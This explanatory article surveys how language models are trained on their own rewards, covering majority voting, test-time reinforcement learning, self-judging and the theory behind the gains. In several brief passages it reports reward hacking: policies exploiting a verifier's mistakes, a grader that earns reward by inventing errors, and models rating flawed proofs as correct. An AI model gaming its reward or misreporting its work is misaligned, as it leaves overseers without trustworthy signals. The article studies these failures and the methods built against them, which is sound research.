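Nobody checked whether the winning answers were correct, but Huang and colleagues found that on GSM8K an answer's share of the votes was a good predictor of its accuracy. Wrong answers that won the vote tended to have fewer supporting solutions, so they contributed less to the training data. With voting at test time both before and after training, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. A single answer from the trained model was about as accurate as the original model's voted answer, and sometimes more accurate.

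This is supervised fine-tuning on labels that the original model produced once. Reinforcement learning instead takes new votes from the model's answers as it improves, and the model also learns from the rejected solutions.

### Self-Rewarded Training

Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), a method from 2025, uses the vote in place of the answer key in RLVR. Each training step works as follows:

1. The current policy writes a group of rollouts for each question.
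2. A program extracts the final answer from each rollout.
3. The program finds the mode, which is the most common answer.
4. Every rollout with that answer gets a reward of 1, and every other rollout gets 0.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm such as GRPO updates the policy, and the updated policy votes in the next step.

Suppose five of eight rollouts answer 12 and three answer 15. The votes split as in the car problem, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the advantages are about +0.77 for each 12 and −1.29 for each 15, whichever answer is right. If the right answer is 15, rewards based on an answer key would instead give each 15 an advantage of +1.29 and each 12 an advantage of −0.77, so voting gives every rollout an advantage with the wrong sign.

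The advantages also depend on how the vote splits:

| Votes for the winner, out of 8 | Advantage of each winning rollout | Advantage of each other rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none left |

An answer that wins with only two votes is the least trustworthy, yet GRPO reinforces each of its rollouts the most. GRPO also most strongly discourages a single rollout that disagrees with seven others, even if it is the only correct one.

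In the SRT experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated 32 rollouts per question. When trained on questions from MATH and past AIME competitions, it did nearly as well as a model trained with the correct answers. On the harder problem set released with *DAPO*, it reached about 75% of the result obtained with correct answers. The votes also became more accurate during training, so later steps had better labels. These are early results, however, and accuracy collapsed when training on the harder set continued.

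Agreement on the final answer also doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning behind it. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, give the example of a multiple-choice question about the temperature of water whose molecules form a rigid lattice. One solution reaches the correct answer, 0°C, through the false claim that all the other options, including 32°C, are boiling points, yet it receives the full reward. As they point out, rewards based on correct answers have the same weakness.

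### Test-time reinforcement learning

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the same reward to train on the test questions themselves. Their method, Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), is a form of test-time training, which adapts a model's parameters to the questions it has to answer. Training on a test is normally cheating because the model can learn the answers, but TTRL uses only the questions. The model generates 64 rollouts per question. All 64 vote, but GRPO trains on only 32 of them to save computation. Zuo and colleagues trained separately on each test, with 80 passes through the small AIME 2024 set and 10 through MATH-500.

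The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training. AMC is another mathematics competition.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

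The gains in mathematics are large. On the science questions of GPQA they are small, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse.

Zuo and colleagues also found that single answers from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B were more accurate on average than a 64-sample vote by the original model, so the accuracy of the original votes did not limit what training could achieve. This makes sense if better rollouts produce better labels as training goes on. On MATH-500, TTRL was nearly as accurate as reinforcement learning that used the correct answers to the same questions.

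SRT's developers also tried training on test questions, but they made a tougher comparison by choosing both the original and the trained model's answers by vote among 32 samples per question. The trained model had a noticeable but limited advantage. Someone who already has enough compute to vote on every question would gain less from this kind of training.

#### What the scores show

TTRL scores measure how well a model adapts to a particular set of questions, so they aren't comparable with the scores of a model that has never seen the test. The AIME set also has only 30 questions, so the rise from 12.9% to 40.2% is about eight more correct answers. But when Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark and tested it on the others, accuracy rose there too, so the model had learned something more general than the answers to the questions it trained on.

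Some of what the model learned from TTRL was probably just to finish its answers properly. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 36.3% of the medium-difficulty problems in MATH-500 but only 25.9% of the easiest ones, a gap that is hard to explain by a lack of mathematical skill. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and the limit was 3,072. TTRL cut that average to 624 tokens and raised accuracy on those problems to 71.2%. The untrained model may often have kept writing without giving an answer in the expected form.

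Average scores can also hide losses on individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems while three models trained with TTRL. The models could solve 44.5% of the problems before training. They learned to solve just 0.7% and got worse at 21.6%. The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, got worse at the largest share, 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, even though its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Qwen3-4B got worse at only 0.8%.

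#### Lucky hits

TTRL works on AIME even though the majority vote of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was correct on only 37% of the questions at the start of training. Zuo and colleagues explain this by what they call lucky hits, where a wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0 because it differs from the voted label, even though that label is also wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and eight rollouts answer 15, 15, 7, 9, 18, 20, 24 and 30. The vote picks 15, so the two rollouts that answered 15 are wrongly rewarded, but the other six correctly get 0. At the start of training, 92% of the rewards on AIME were correct.

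That figure overstates the quality of the reward. The untrained model was right only 12.9% of the time, so giving every rollout a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time, yet the model would have learned nothing. In the example, the only positive rewards are the two incorrect ones, and GRPO gives each of those rollouts an advantage of +1.73. Lucky hits discourage many wrong answers, but the policy still learns to prefer another wrong answer.

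### Grouping answers by meaning

Votes are easy to count when the answers are numbers, but a program that compares text would count "the price will fall" and "the product will get cheaper" as different answers. Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), which Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, first clusters the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other.

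EMPO also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a graded reward, which for each rollout is the share of all rollouts that fall in its cluster. If eight rollouts form clusters of four, three and one, their rewards are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, and their GRPO advantages are about +0.77, −0.26 and −2.32. A majority vote would have given the largest cluster an advantage of +1 and all other rollouts −1. EMPO therefore discourages a common second-place answer much less than an answer that appears only once.

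The name refers to semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning:

H = −Σ (share of rollouts in cluster) · log(share of rollouts in cluster)

Semantic entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, even if their wording differs, whereas the token entropy in the previous section rises when the model is unsure how to phrase an answer. EMPO also uses semantic entropy to choose its training questions. It skips those with very high entropy, where the largest cluster is unreliable, and those with very low entropy, where more training could make the model overconfident.

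For mathematics, rules can decide whether two answers are equal. For other subjects, Zhang, Wu and colleagues used a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. They argue that this isn't outside supervision, because the model doesn't judge which answer is better. The model's quality still matters, since an earlier 300-million-parameter one grouped answers poorly and training with it frequently ended in reward hacking.

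EMPO hasn't solved the problem for long answers, either. It compares only the final answer, which the model writes in a marked box. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also left out questions that asked for a proof or had a long reference answer. They extended agreement rewards from numbers to short phrases and formulas, but essays or advice would be much harder to sort into clusters.

In mathematics, EMPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five tests from 30.7% to 48.1%, slightly above the 46.8% reached by GRPO with correct answers. However, the untrained model's score depends heavily on the test conditions. It was 64.8% on MATH in the EMPO experiments, but only 46.7% on MATH-500 in the TTRL experiments.

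On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, EMPO raised Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 50.1%, while GRPO with correct answers reached 54.5%. But the untrained model reached 46.8% when its prompt included five worked examples, so most of EMPO's gain was available without training. For the 14-billion-parameter model, EMPO did clearly better than the worked examples, with 58.8% against 51.4%.

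EMPO failed with the base versions of Llama 3, whose answers were so inconsistent that training didn't converge. It worked with a Llama model that had already been trained to follow instructions. An agreement reward evidently needs a model whose answers agree to some extent before training starts.

### When the right answer is in the minority

On difficult questions, the correct answer may appear in some rollouts but lose the vote. Training then makes it rarer, so it gets fewer votes the next time. Lin and colleagues looked at the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at or never solved. Early in training, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes on these problems. By the last third of training it won almost none, and the model rarely recovered on problems it had got worse at.

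TTRL-Guard, a proposed remedy, tracks how often the winning answer to a question changes from one step to the next, which requires no labels. While the winner keeps changing, the method reduces the reward and gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes. If the model's answers to such a question then settle on one, the method skips many of the updates for that question. Across four mathematics tests, TTRL-Guard raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 45.5%, from 42.3% with ordinary TTRL. The Llama model's average rose from 24.1% to 29.2%.

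Other methods also limit the influence of close votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding the most common answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise only discouraging the least likely answers. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2026) use all the answers instead of only the most common one, and penalise questions on which the rollouts rarely agree.

Being cautious about close votes doesn't help when a large majority is wrong. *Self-Harmony* has the model rephrase the question and favors answers that stay the same for both versions. This could expose a mistake that depends on a particular wording, but the error in the car problem would probably occur with both wordings. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an outside tool, which can reject a wrong answer even when most of the model's answers agree on it, but the reward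 then no longer comes from the model alone.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, presented at ICML in 2026, Wu, Tan and colleagues describe a self-reflective version of TTRL that uses the model's own judgement instead of a vote count to choose the label. A program groups the rollouts by final answer and picks one from each group. The model summarises the main steps of each selected rollout, compares the summaries and chooses the most plausible solution. That solution's answer becomes the label, even if it had two votes and another answer had thirty. On AIME 2024, the method raised Qwen3-8B from 29.1% to 55.8%, 9.1 points more than ordinary TTRL achieved.

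This can only work if at least one rollout contains the correct answer and the model is better at recognising a good solution than at producing one.

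## How can a model grade its own answers in writing?

A self-judgement reward comes from the model's own written verdict on its answer. It can be used for essays, advice and proofs, which have no short final answer to vote on.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* is an early version of the idea. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers, so they wrote 16 principles and had a model apply them. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

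Training starts with a helpful RLHF model that also complies with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. When prompted to identify what is harmful about its answer, the model writes that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. It is then prompted to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the plan. The model critiques and revises its answer four times for each request, using a randomly chosen principle each time. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

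Many of the critiques were inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models did about as well when they rewrote an answer without criticising it first.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful request, and a feedback model answers a multiple-choice question about which one better fits a principle. In the basic version, the feedback model writes no explanation, and the method uses the probabilities it assigns to the options "A" and "B". The method rescales these to sum to 1, so 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25, and trains a preference model (another name for a reward model) to predict them. Bai and colleagues also let the feedback model reason in writing before answering. It was then almost certain of one option, and training went better when they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

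The preference model learned from 182,831 of these AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The rest of the pipeline is ordinary RLHF. Crowdworkers judged the resulting 52-billion-parameter models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human comparisons for both qualities. But the test somewhat favoured the new method, because crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, whereas the older human comparisons had probably rewarded evasion. With too much training, the new models also became preachy and began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

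Only part of Constitutional AI is self-feedback. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers during supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. In the reinforcement learning stage, the judge is usually a pretrained model that Bai and colleagues describe as independent. It is an earlier version of the policy only if the policy started from that same network. When the judge reasons in writing, it is the helpful RLHF model, which has already been trained on human comparisons. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples in the prompts and 42,496 of the harmful requests, and made every helpfulness comparison.

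### Self-Rewarding Language Models

The preference model in Constitutional AI stays fixed while the policy trains. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, wanted the judge to improve along with the policy, so they used one model for both jobs. They started from Meta's Llama 2 70B and proceeded as follows:

1. They fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset, and on 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer.
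2. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new requests resembling those in the dataset.
3. The model in training wrote four candidate answers to each request.
4. The same model graded each answer out of five, three times over, and the method averaged the scores.
5. The best and worst answers to each request became a preference pair for DPO, unless their scores were equal.
6. The updated model repeated the process from step 2.

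The model adds up the score one point at a time, following the grading prompt. An answer earns the first point for being relevant, the second for covering much of the question, and the third for answering its basic elements usefully. It earns the fourth for being well organised and helpful, and the fifth for showing expert knowledge with nothing superfluous. The model also writes a short justification for the score.

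The wording of this prompt strongly affects how often the model agrees with human raters. Before it had seen any grading examples, the model ordered 65.1% of answer pairs the same way as the raters with this prompt, but 26.6% with a different five-point prompt that described each score as a separate level of quality.

The grading examples contain human judgement too. Open Assistant includes several answers to each request, and people have ranked these answers but not graded them. Yuan and colleagues had a fine-tuned model write the grades and kept only those that matched the human ranking.

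The table shows the results after each stage. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Judging accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the model ranks in the same order as people did.

| Llama 2 70B | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 (human-derived data only) | 9.94% | 78.7% |
| Iteration 2 | 15.38% | 80.4% |
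| Iteration 3 | 20.44% | 81.7% |

The first of the three iterations is the initial fine-tuning, so the model trained on its own grades only twice. In early 2024, its final score was higher than those of Claude 2 (17.19%) and a 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%), though all three models are now long out of date.

The model's grading accuracy rose even though the later rounds contained no new grading examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is a form of instruction following, so a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at grading. Still, the two rounds of self-training added only three points, while the examples based on human rankings had added 13.6, raising accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7%.

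The rise in the win rate is also hard to interpret, because the average answer more than doubled in length between the first iteration and the third, and language-model judges tend to prefer long answers. When Yuan and colleagues judged answers to 50 requests without knowing which model had written them, they also found that later versions did better. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues also used Claude 2, rather than the model's own feedback, to compare saved versions of the model and decide when to stop training.

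### Judging the judgements

Self-Rewarding trains the model to write better answers, but any improvement in its grading is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also trains the model to grade. The same model writes answers as the actor, grades them as the judge, and compares two of its own gradings as the meta-judge.

For each request, the actor writes seven answers and the judge grades each one eleven times. The method averages each answer's grades into a score. To keep answers from growing longer, it selects the shortest answer whose score is close to the highest as the preferred answer, and the longest of those near the bottom as the rejected one. If the scores run from 2.8 to 4.8 and the tolerance is a tenth of that range, every answer that scores at least 4.6 counts as close to the highest.

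To train the judge, the method picks the answer whose eleven grades vary most, because the judge is least consistent there. The meta-judge compares two gradings of that answer at a time and chooses the one that applies the grading rules more accurately. It sees each pair in both orders, since models often favour whichever text comes first. The method uses these comparisons to calculate an Elo rating for each grading, as in chess, and makes a DPO pair from the highest- and lowest-rated gradings.

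Wu and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned it on the grading examples from the earlier work, and ran four rounds with 5,000 requests each. They also ran Self-Rewarding with the same length rule. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, statistically corrected for length, and scores on Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
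| Before training | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| After the grading examples | 25.5% | 24.2% |
| Self-Rewarding, four rounds | 35.5% | 27.3% |
| Meta-Rewarding, four rounds | 39.4% | 29.1% |

Most of the improvement on AlpacaEval came without a meta-judge, and adding one contributed about four points. On Arena-Hard, the difference it made was smaller than the margin of error. On one test of judging, the Meta-Rewarding model agreed with GPT-4 on 72.3% of untied pairs after two rounds, compared with 60.0% for Self-Rewarding. After four rounds, the Self-Rewarding model had nearly caught up, at 78.4% to 79.3%, although its judge had received no direct training. Wu and colleagues trained the Meta-Rewarding judge only in the first two rounds, because growing biases in the meta-judge hindered further progress.

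Another layer of judgement adds no outside evidence. If the model's criteria for a good answer are wrong, it can make the same mistake in all three roles.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model recognises good answers and how well it writes them. Its size depends on the task. Checking an answer to the car problem takes about as much work as solving it, but in Countdown, a number puzzle, checking is far easier than solving.

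In Countdown, a player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. Suppose the numbers are 3, 7, 8 and 50 and the target is 85. There are 7,680 ways to order the four numbers, choose three operations and place the brackets, although many are equivalent. Checking the solution (8 − 3) × 7 + 50 only requires confirming that it uses each number once and that 35 + 50 is 85.

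He and colleagues tested self-verification on Countdown puzzles. They trained the base models Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on 4,000 puzzles and held out 1,000 more for validation. The model writes an expression, then judges in response to a second prompt whether the expression is a valid solution. Its verdict, true or false, is the reward. The researchers compared this with a confidence reward based on log-probability and with rewards from exact arithmetic. Both models reached higher validation accuracy with self-verification than with the confidence reward.

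He and colleagues also measured how often the verdicts agreed with exact arithmetic. This reward accuracy dropped at around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 0.5. The true reward, the share of expressions that were actually correct, rose throughout. They conclude that the policy began to exploit the verifier's mistakes but then learned to solve the puzzles.

The rise in true reward is stronger evidence than the recovery in reward accuracy, which doesn't necessarily mean that the model got better at checking. A verifier that tossed a coin would be right half the time, and one that accepted everything would become more accurate as more of the expressions became correct.

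Self-verification also depended on how well the model followed instructions. He et al. tried two checking prompts. The first was a short list of conditions adapted from *RLSR* (2025). The second added detail, telling the model to reject empty or invalid expressions immediately and not to look for its own solution. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned only with the detailed prompt. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

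*RLSR* had earlier reported that self-judging could come close to formal verification on Countdown and on problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus contest. An integral is also easier to check than to find, because differentiating it should give back the original function.

### Self-feedback or an outside check?

He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward, arguing that a procedure for checking arithmetic stays equally reliable however capable the policy becomes.

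That is true of a calculator, but in their experiment the model did the checking. Its reliability depended on the prompt's wording and fell for a while during training, which would not happen with a calculator. The reward came from the model's own judgement, so it was self-feedback.

Checking a Countdown answer still differs from grading an essay, because arithmetic determines which verdict is right. Yang and colleagues classify rewards both by their origin and by what grounds them outside the model, and Countdown shows why the distinction helps. The verdict originates in the model, but training can't change what the expression equals, so anyone can check a sample of verdicts and count the errors. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn from its own checks when the rules are clear, but it provides little evidence about tasks where competent people disagree on what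 a good answer is.

A short program can check Countdown answers, so there is no practical reason to have a model judge them instead. Self-verification would be more useful for tasks that have definite standards but no program to apply them.

### Proofs in ordinary language

A proof assistant can't check a mathematical proof written in ordinary language unless someone first translates it into a formal language. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language and find the errors in them.

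A model asked to assess its own proof tended to rate it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the model, therefore began with human grades. Mathematicians scored a set of model-written proofs, giving 1 to a proof that was complete and rigorous, 0.5 to one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to one that was fundamentally flawed. DeepSeek then trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and predict its score. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematician's.

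The verifier can still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the errors. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues used further expert grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported errors were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's assessment. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores remained just as accurate.

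The proof-writing model starts as a copy of the verifier. It writes a proof and then its own analysis and score, and if the format is right, it receives the reward

R = 0.76 · (proof score) + 0.24 · (accuracy of self-score) · (quality of self-analysis)

The verifier supplies the proof score and judges the self-analysis. If the proof scores 0 but the model claims a score of 1, its self-score has an accuracy of 0 and the total reward is 0. If the model admits that the proof fails and correctly explains why, it receives 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-analysis receives 1. The model therefore gets a higher reward for admitting an error than for hiding it, and the highest reward for fixing the error before it finishes.

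As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, and Shao and colleagues gradually automated the grading. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any errors it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score, and if no analysis found a genuine error, it received a 1. The procedure discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human grading entirely, and spot checks showed that they agreed well with expert opinion.

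The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the model's own grades. The proofs took a lot of computation: for each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each one, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

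DeepSeekMath-V2 combines human feedback and self-feedback. The model learned what counts as a valid proof from experts, and by the end it was producing its own training labels. AI systems have since gone well beyond competition mathematics, so the work remains interesting mainly for how it trains the judge.

### Research reports and creative writing

Research reports and stories have no agreed test of correctness. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a training system that combines verifiable rewards with a "self-critique rubric reward." For tasks without a checkable result, the model grades its own answers against rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria.

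Moonshot AI used self-critique for only some tasks. In mathematics and coding, the rewards came from known solutions and software tests, according to *Born To Be Agentic*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* announcement says that rollouts on such checkable tasks are also used to keep the critic up to date. This could stop the critic from falling behind as the policy changes, but accuracy on mathematics may not carry over to judging prose. Kimi K2's benchmark scores reflect the whole training recipe, so they don't show how much self-critique contributed.

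Rubrics have become a common way to turn a written verdict into a reward. In the version that *Dr.Credit* (2026) describes for research agents, a judge gives the answer a score sₖ between 0 and 1 on each criterion, and each criterion has a weight wₖ:

r = Σ wₖ · sₖ / Σ wₖ

If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and the answer scores 1, 0.5 and 0 on them, the reward is (3 + 1 + 0) / 6, or about 0.67. With GRPO, every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, so the reward doesn't show which of an agent's searches helped.

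Several systems from 2026 use rubrics but give the grading to a designated judge model. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model research a topic and then write a rubric of small, specific requirements, which a judge marks as met or not met. *Writer-R1* (2026) shows the policy the rubric while it writes and uses Qwen3-32B to score the result. For long stories, *POLARIS* (2026) uses a frontier model as the judge at every GRPO step, partly because an ordinary reward model can become outdated as the policy's writing changes. When the judge is a separate model, the training is RLAIF but not self-feedback.

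SpyRL, also from 2026, avoids the separate judge by turning writing into a game. According to 机器之心's *走出数学与代码，大模型还能自我进化吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report, several players write a summary or story from the same source material, but one randomly chosen player, the spy, gets a version with important passages missing. The players then read all the texts and vote on who the spy is. A correct vote earns a reward, and a player whose text attracts suspicion loses some reward. The program running the game has a record of who the spy is, so it can check the votes without human labels.

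SpyRL raised Qwen3-4B's ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, from 30.2 to 36.7 on summaries of government reports. In a blind test of creative writing, ten doctoral students preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 80% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 85% on another.

The game combines an outside check with self-feedback. The reward for identifying the spy depends on a recorded fact, but the reward for writing depends on the players' suspicions, which can be mistaken. The votes also measure only whether a text seems to lack information. A complete but dull story might attract no suspicion, while an unusual one that leaves things out on purpose could look like the spy's.

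## Where do the gains come from if no new information enters?

A model that grades its own answers learns no new facts. The training questions may be new, but they come without solutions, and the rewards depend only on what the model already contains. Yet accuracy often rises by ten or twenty points. This gain seems to conflict with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that self-training can't create information the model lacks.

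Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, suggest that the model has useful knowledge that is hard to extract. The inequality limits the amount of information, but not the work needed to use it. For example, the prime factors of 8,051 follow from the number, but most people would need a while to find 83 and 97.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards the answers with the highest self-reward. The self-reward can be any score that comes from the model alone, such as a confidence measure or a written grade. A fully sharpened model always gives the answer with the highest self-reward.

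Their mathematical results use the simplest self-reward, the log-probability that the original model assigns to the whole answer. If y* is the original model's most probable answer to a question, a new model is (ε, δ)-sharpened when it assigns y* a probability of at least 1 − δ on at least a fraction 1 − ε of questions. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, it must give y* at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of questions. The definition doesn't require y* to be correct, so sharpening raises accuracy only if the answers with the highest self-reward also tend to be right.

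Greedy decoding needs no training, but it can miss the most probable answer because it chooses one token at a time. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, three continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.2. After B, one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that complete answer has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with A and misses it. Finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no efficient general method is known, while calculating the probability of a given answer is easy.

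Greedy decoding always finds y* once the probability of y* exceeds one half, so training can make an answer easy to reach without removing all the others. Huang, Block and colleagues tested this kind of search by sampling 50 answers to each question and keeping the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this method was often more accurate than greedy decoding. They then fine-tuned some of the models on the selected answers, and those models became more accurate without repeated sampling.

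The original model must sometimes produce the correct answer, y*. If y* has a probability of 0.01, it takes 100 samples on average to see it once. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows with the average of 1/π(y* | x), although methods that deliberately explore unusual answers can sometimes need fewer.

### The generation-verification gap

How much a model can gain from its own verdicts depends on how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn the generation-verification gap into an exact measure of this:

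gap = (accuracy after reweighting answers by the model's verdicts) − (accuracy before)

The simplest way to reweight the answers is to discard those that the model scores below a threshold. If 40% of all its answers are right and 55% of the accepted ones are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. A model that accepts answers at random has a gap of zero. The relative gap divides the gap by the share of all answers that are wrong, here 15/60, or 0.25. Song and colleagues calculate the relative gap for each question and average the results.

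The gap varies greatly between tasks. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Qwen-2 models with up to 72 billion parameters gave the right answer up to 41% of the time, but their gaps were all below one percentage point. A model that has never learned a fact usually can't recognise the correct answer either. The 72-billion-parameter model solved only 8.8% of small sudoku puzzles, but its gap was 17 points, so filtering nearly tripled its accuracy. The models with 7 billion parameters or fewer had almost no gap on sudoku, even though checking a finished puzzle is easy in principle.

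Very small models also did not benefit from their own grading in mathematics. With some grading methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute.

The gap also shrinks as training continues. Song and colleagues repeatedly filtered answers to GSM8K questions and fine-tuned four Qwen-1.5 models on the ones that passed. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

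### What repeated majority votes do

He et al. derive how a majority-vote reward changes the policy. As in DPO, the optimal policy multiplies each rollout's probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The multiplier is exp(1/β) for rollouts that reach the majority answer and 1 for the rest.

Let p be the total probability of all rollouts that end in the winning answer. Before rescaling, the winning rollouts have a weight of p · e^(1/β), and the others have a weight of 1 − p. The new probability of the winning answer is therefore

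p_new = p · e^(1/β) / [p · e^(1/β) + (1 − p)]

With β = 1, the multiplier is about 2.72. If p starts at 0.40, the new value is 1.09 / (1.09 + 0.60), or 0.64. Repeating the calculation from the updated policy gives 0.83 and then 0.93. The result is the same whether the winning answer is right or wrong. In the car problem, after three rounds, the model would give the answer that won the votes 93% of the time, even if that was the wrong answer of 45 km/h instead of the correct 40 km/h.

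He and colleagues prove that p converges to 1 under two assumptions. The first is that the same answer wins every vote. The second is that each update moves the model at least a fixed fraction of the way to that round's best policy, since a real training step doesn't go all the way. As p approaches 1, the probability left for other answers shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. The solutions that lead to the winning answer keep their relative probabilities, so the model can still reach it in different ways.

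They tested the assumptions by training on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. For each problem, the same answer won the vote throughout, and its probability rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. Most of their other experiments used only eight rollouts, so an answer with a narrow lead could more easily lose a vote by chance.

The derivation also resets the reference model to the current policy in every round, whereas a KL penalty normally uses a fixed starting model. With a fixed reference and β = 1, the best p would stay at 0.64 however long training continued. But the choice of reference makes little difference at the small values of β used in practice. He et al. normally used no KL penalty, and they set β to 0.005 when they tried one. The multiplier is then e^200, a number with 87 digits, so the best policy gives the winning answer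 almost all the probability even if that answer starts at 1%.

The theorem covers only majority voting. For most confidence rewards, He and colleagues sketch a similar argument, in which raising an answer's probability also raises or maintains its reward. Self-certainty needs a separate analysis because it doesn't always rank more probable answers higher.

### Training on one problem at a time

To see whether training corrects mistakes or strengthens existing preferences, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500. Each run made 100 passes over its problem, with the average log-probability of a rollout as the reward.

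Training changed whether the greedy answer was correct in only three of the 25 cases. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the other 22, the model became more confident in an answer that was already right or wrong. The two improvements came on problems where the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct, even though the greedy answer was not.

But training on one problem can also change the answers to others. In a second experiment, He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems for which the highest-reward rollout was usually wrong. The model's answers to two other problems, which it did not train on in these runs, went from wrong to right. The same two problems had improved in the first experiment, so a small change to the model may have been enough to correct them.

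In a larger and more convincing test, researchers selected 32 questions on which the majority vote was almost always wrong and trained the model to agree with its own votes. Accuracy still rose on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, so the model must have learned something useful besides the wrong answers.

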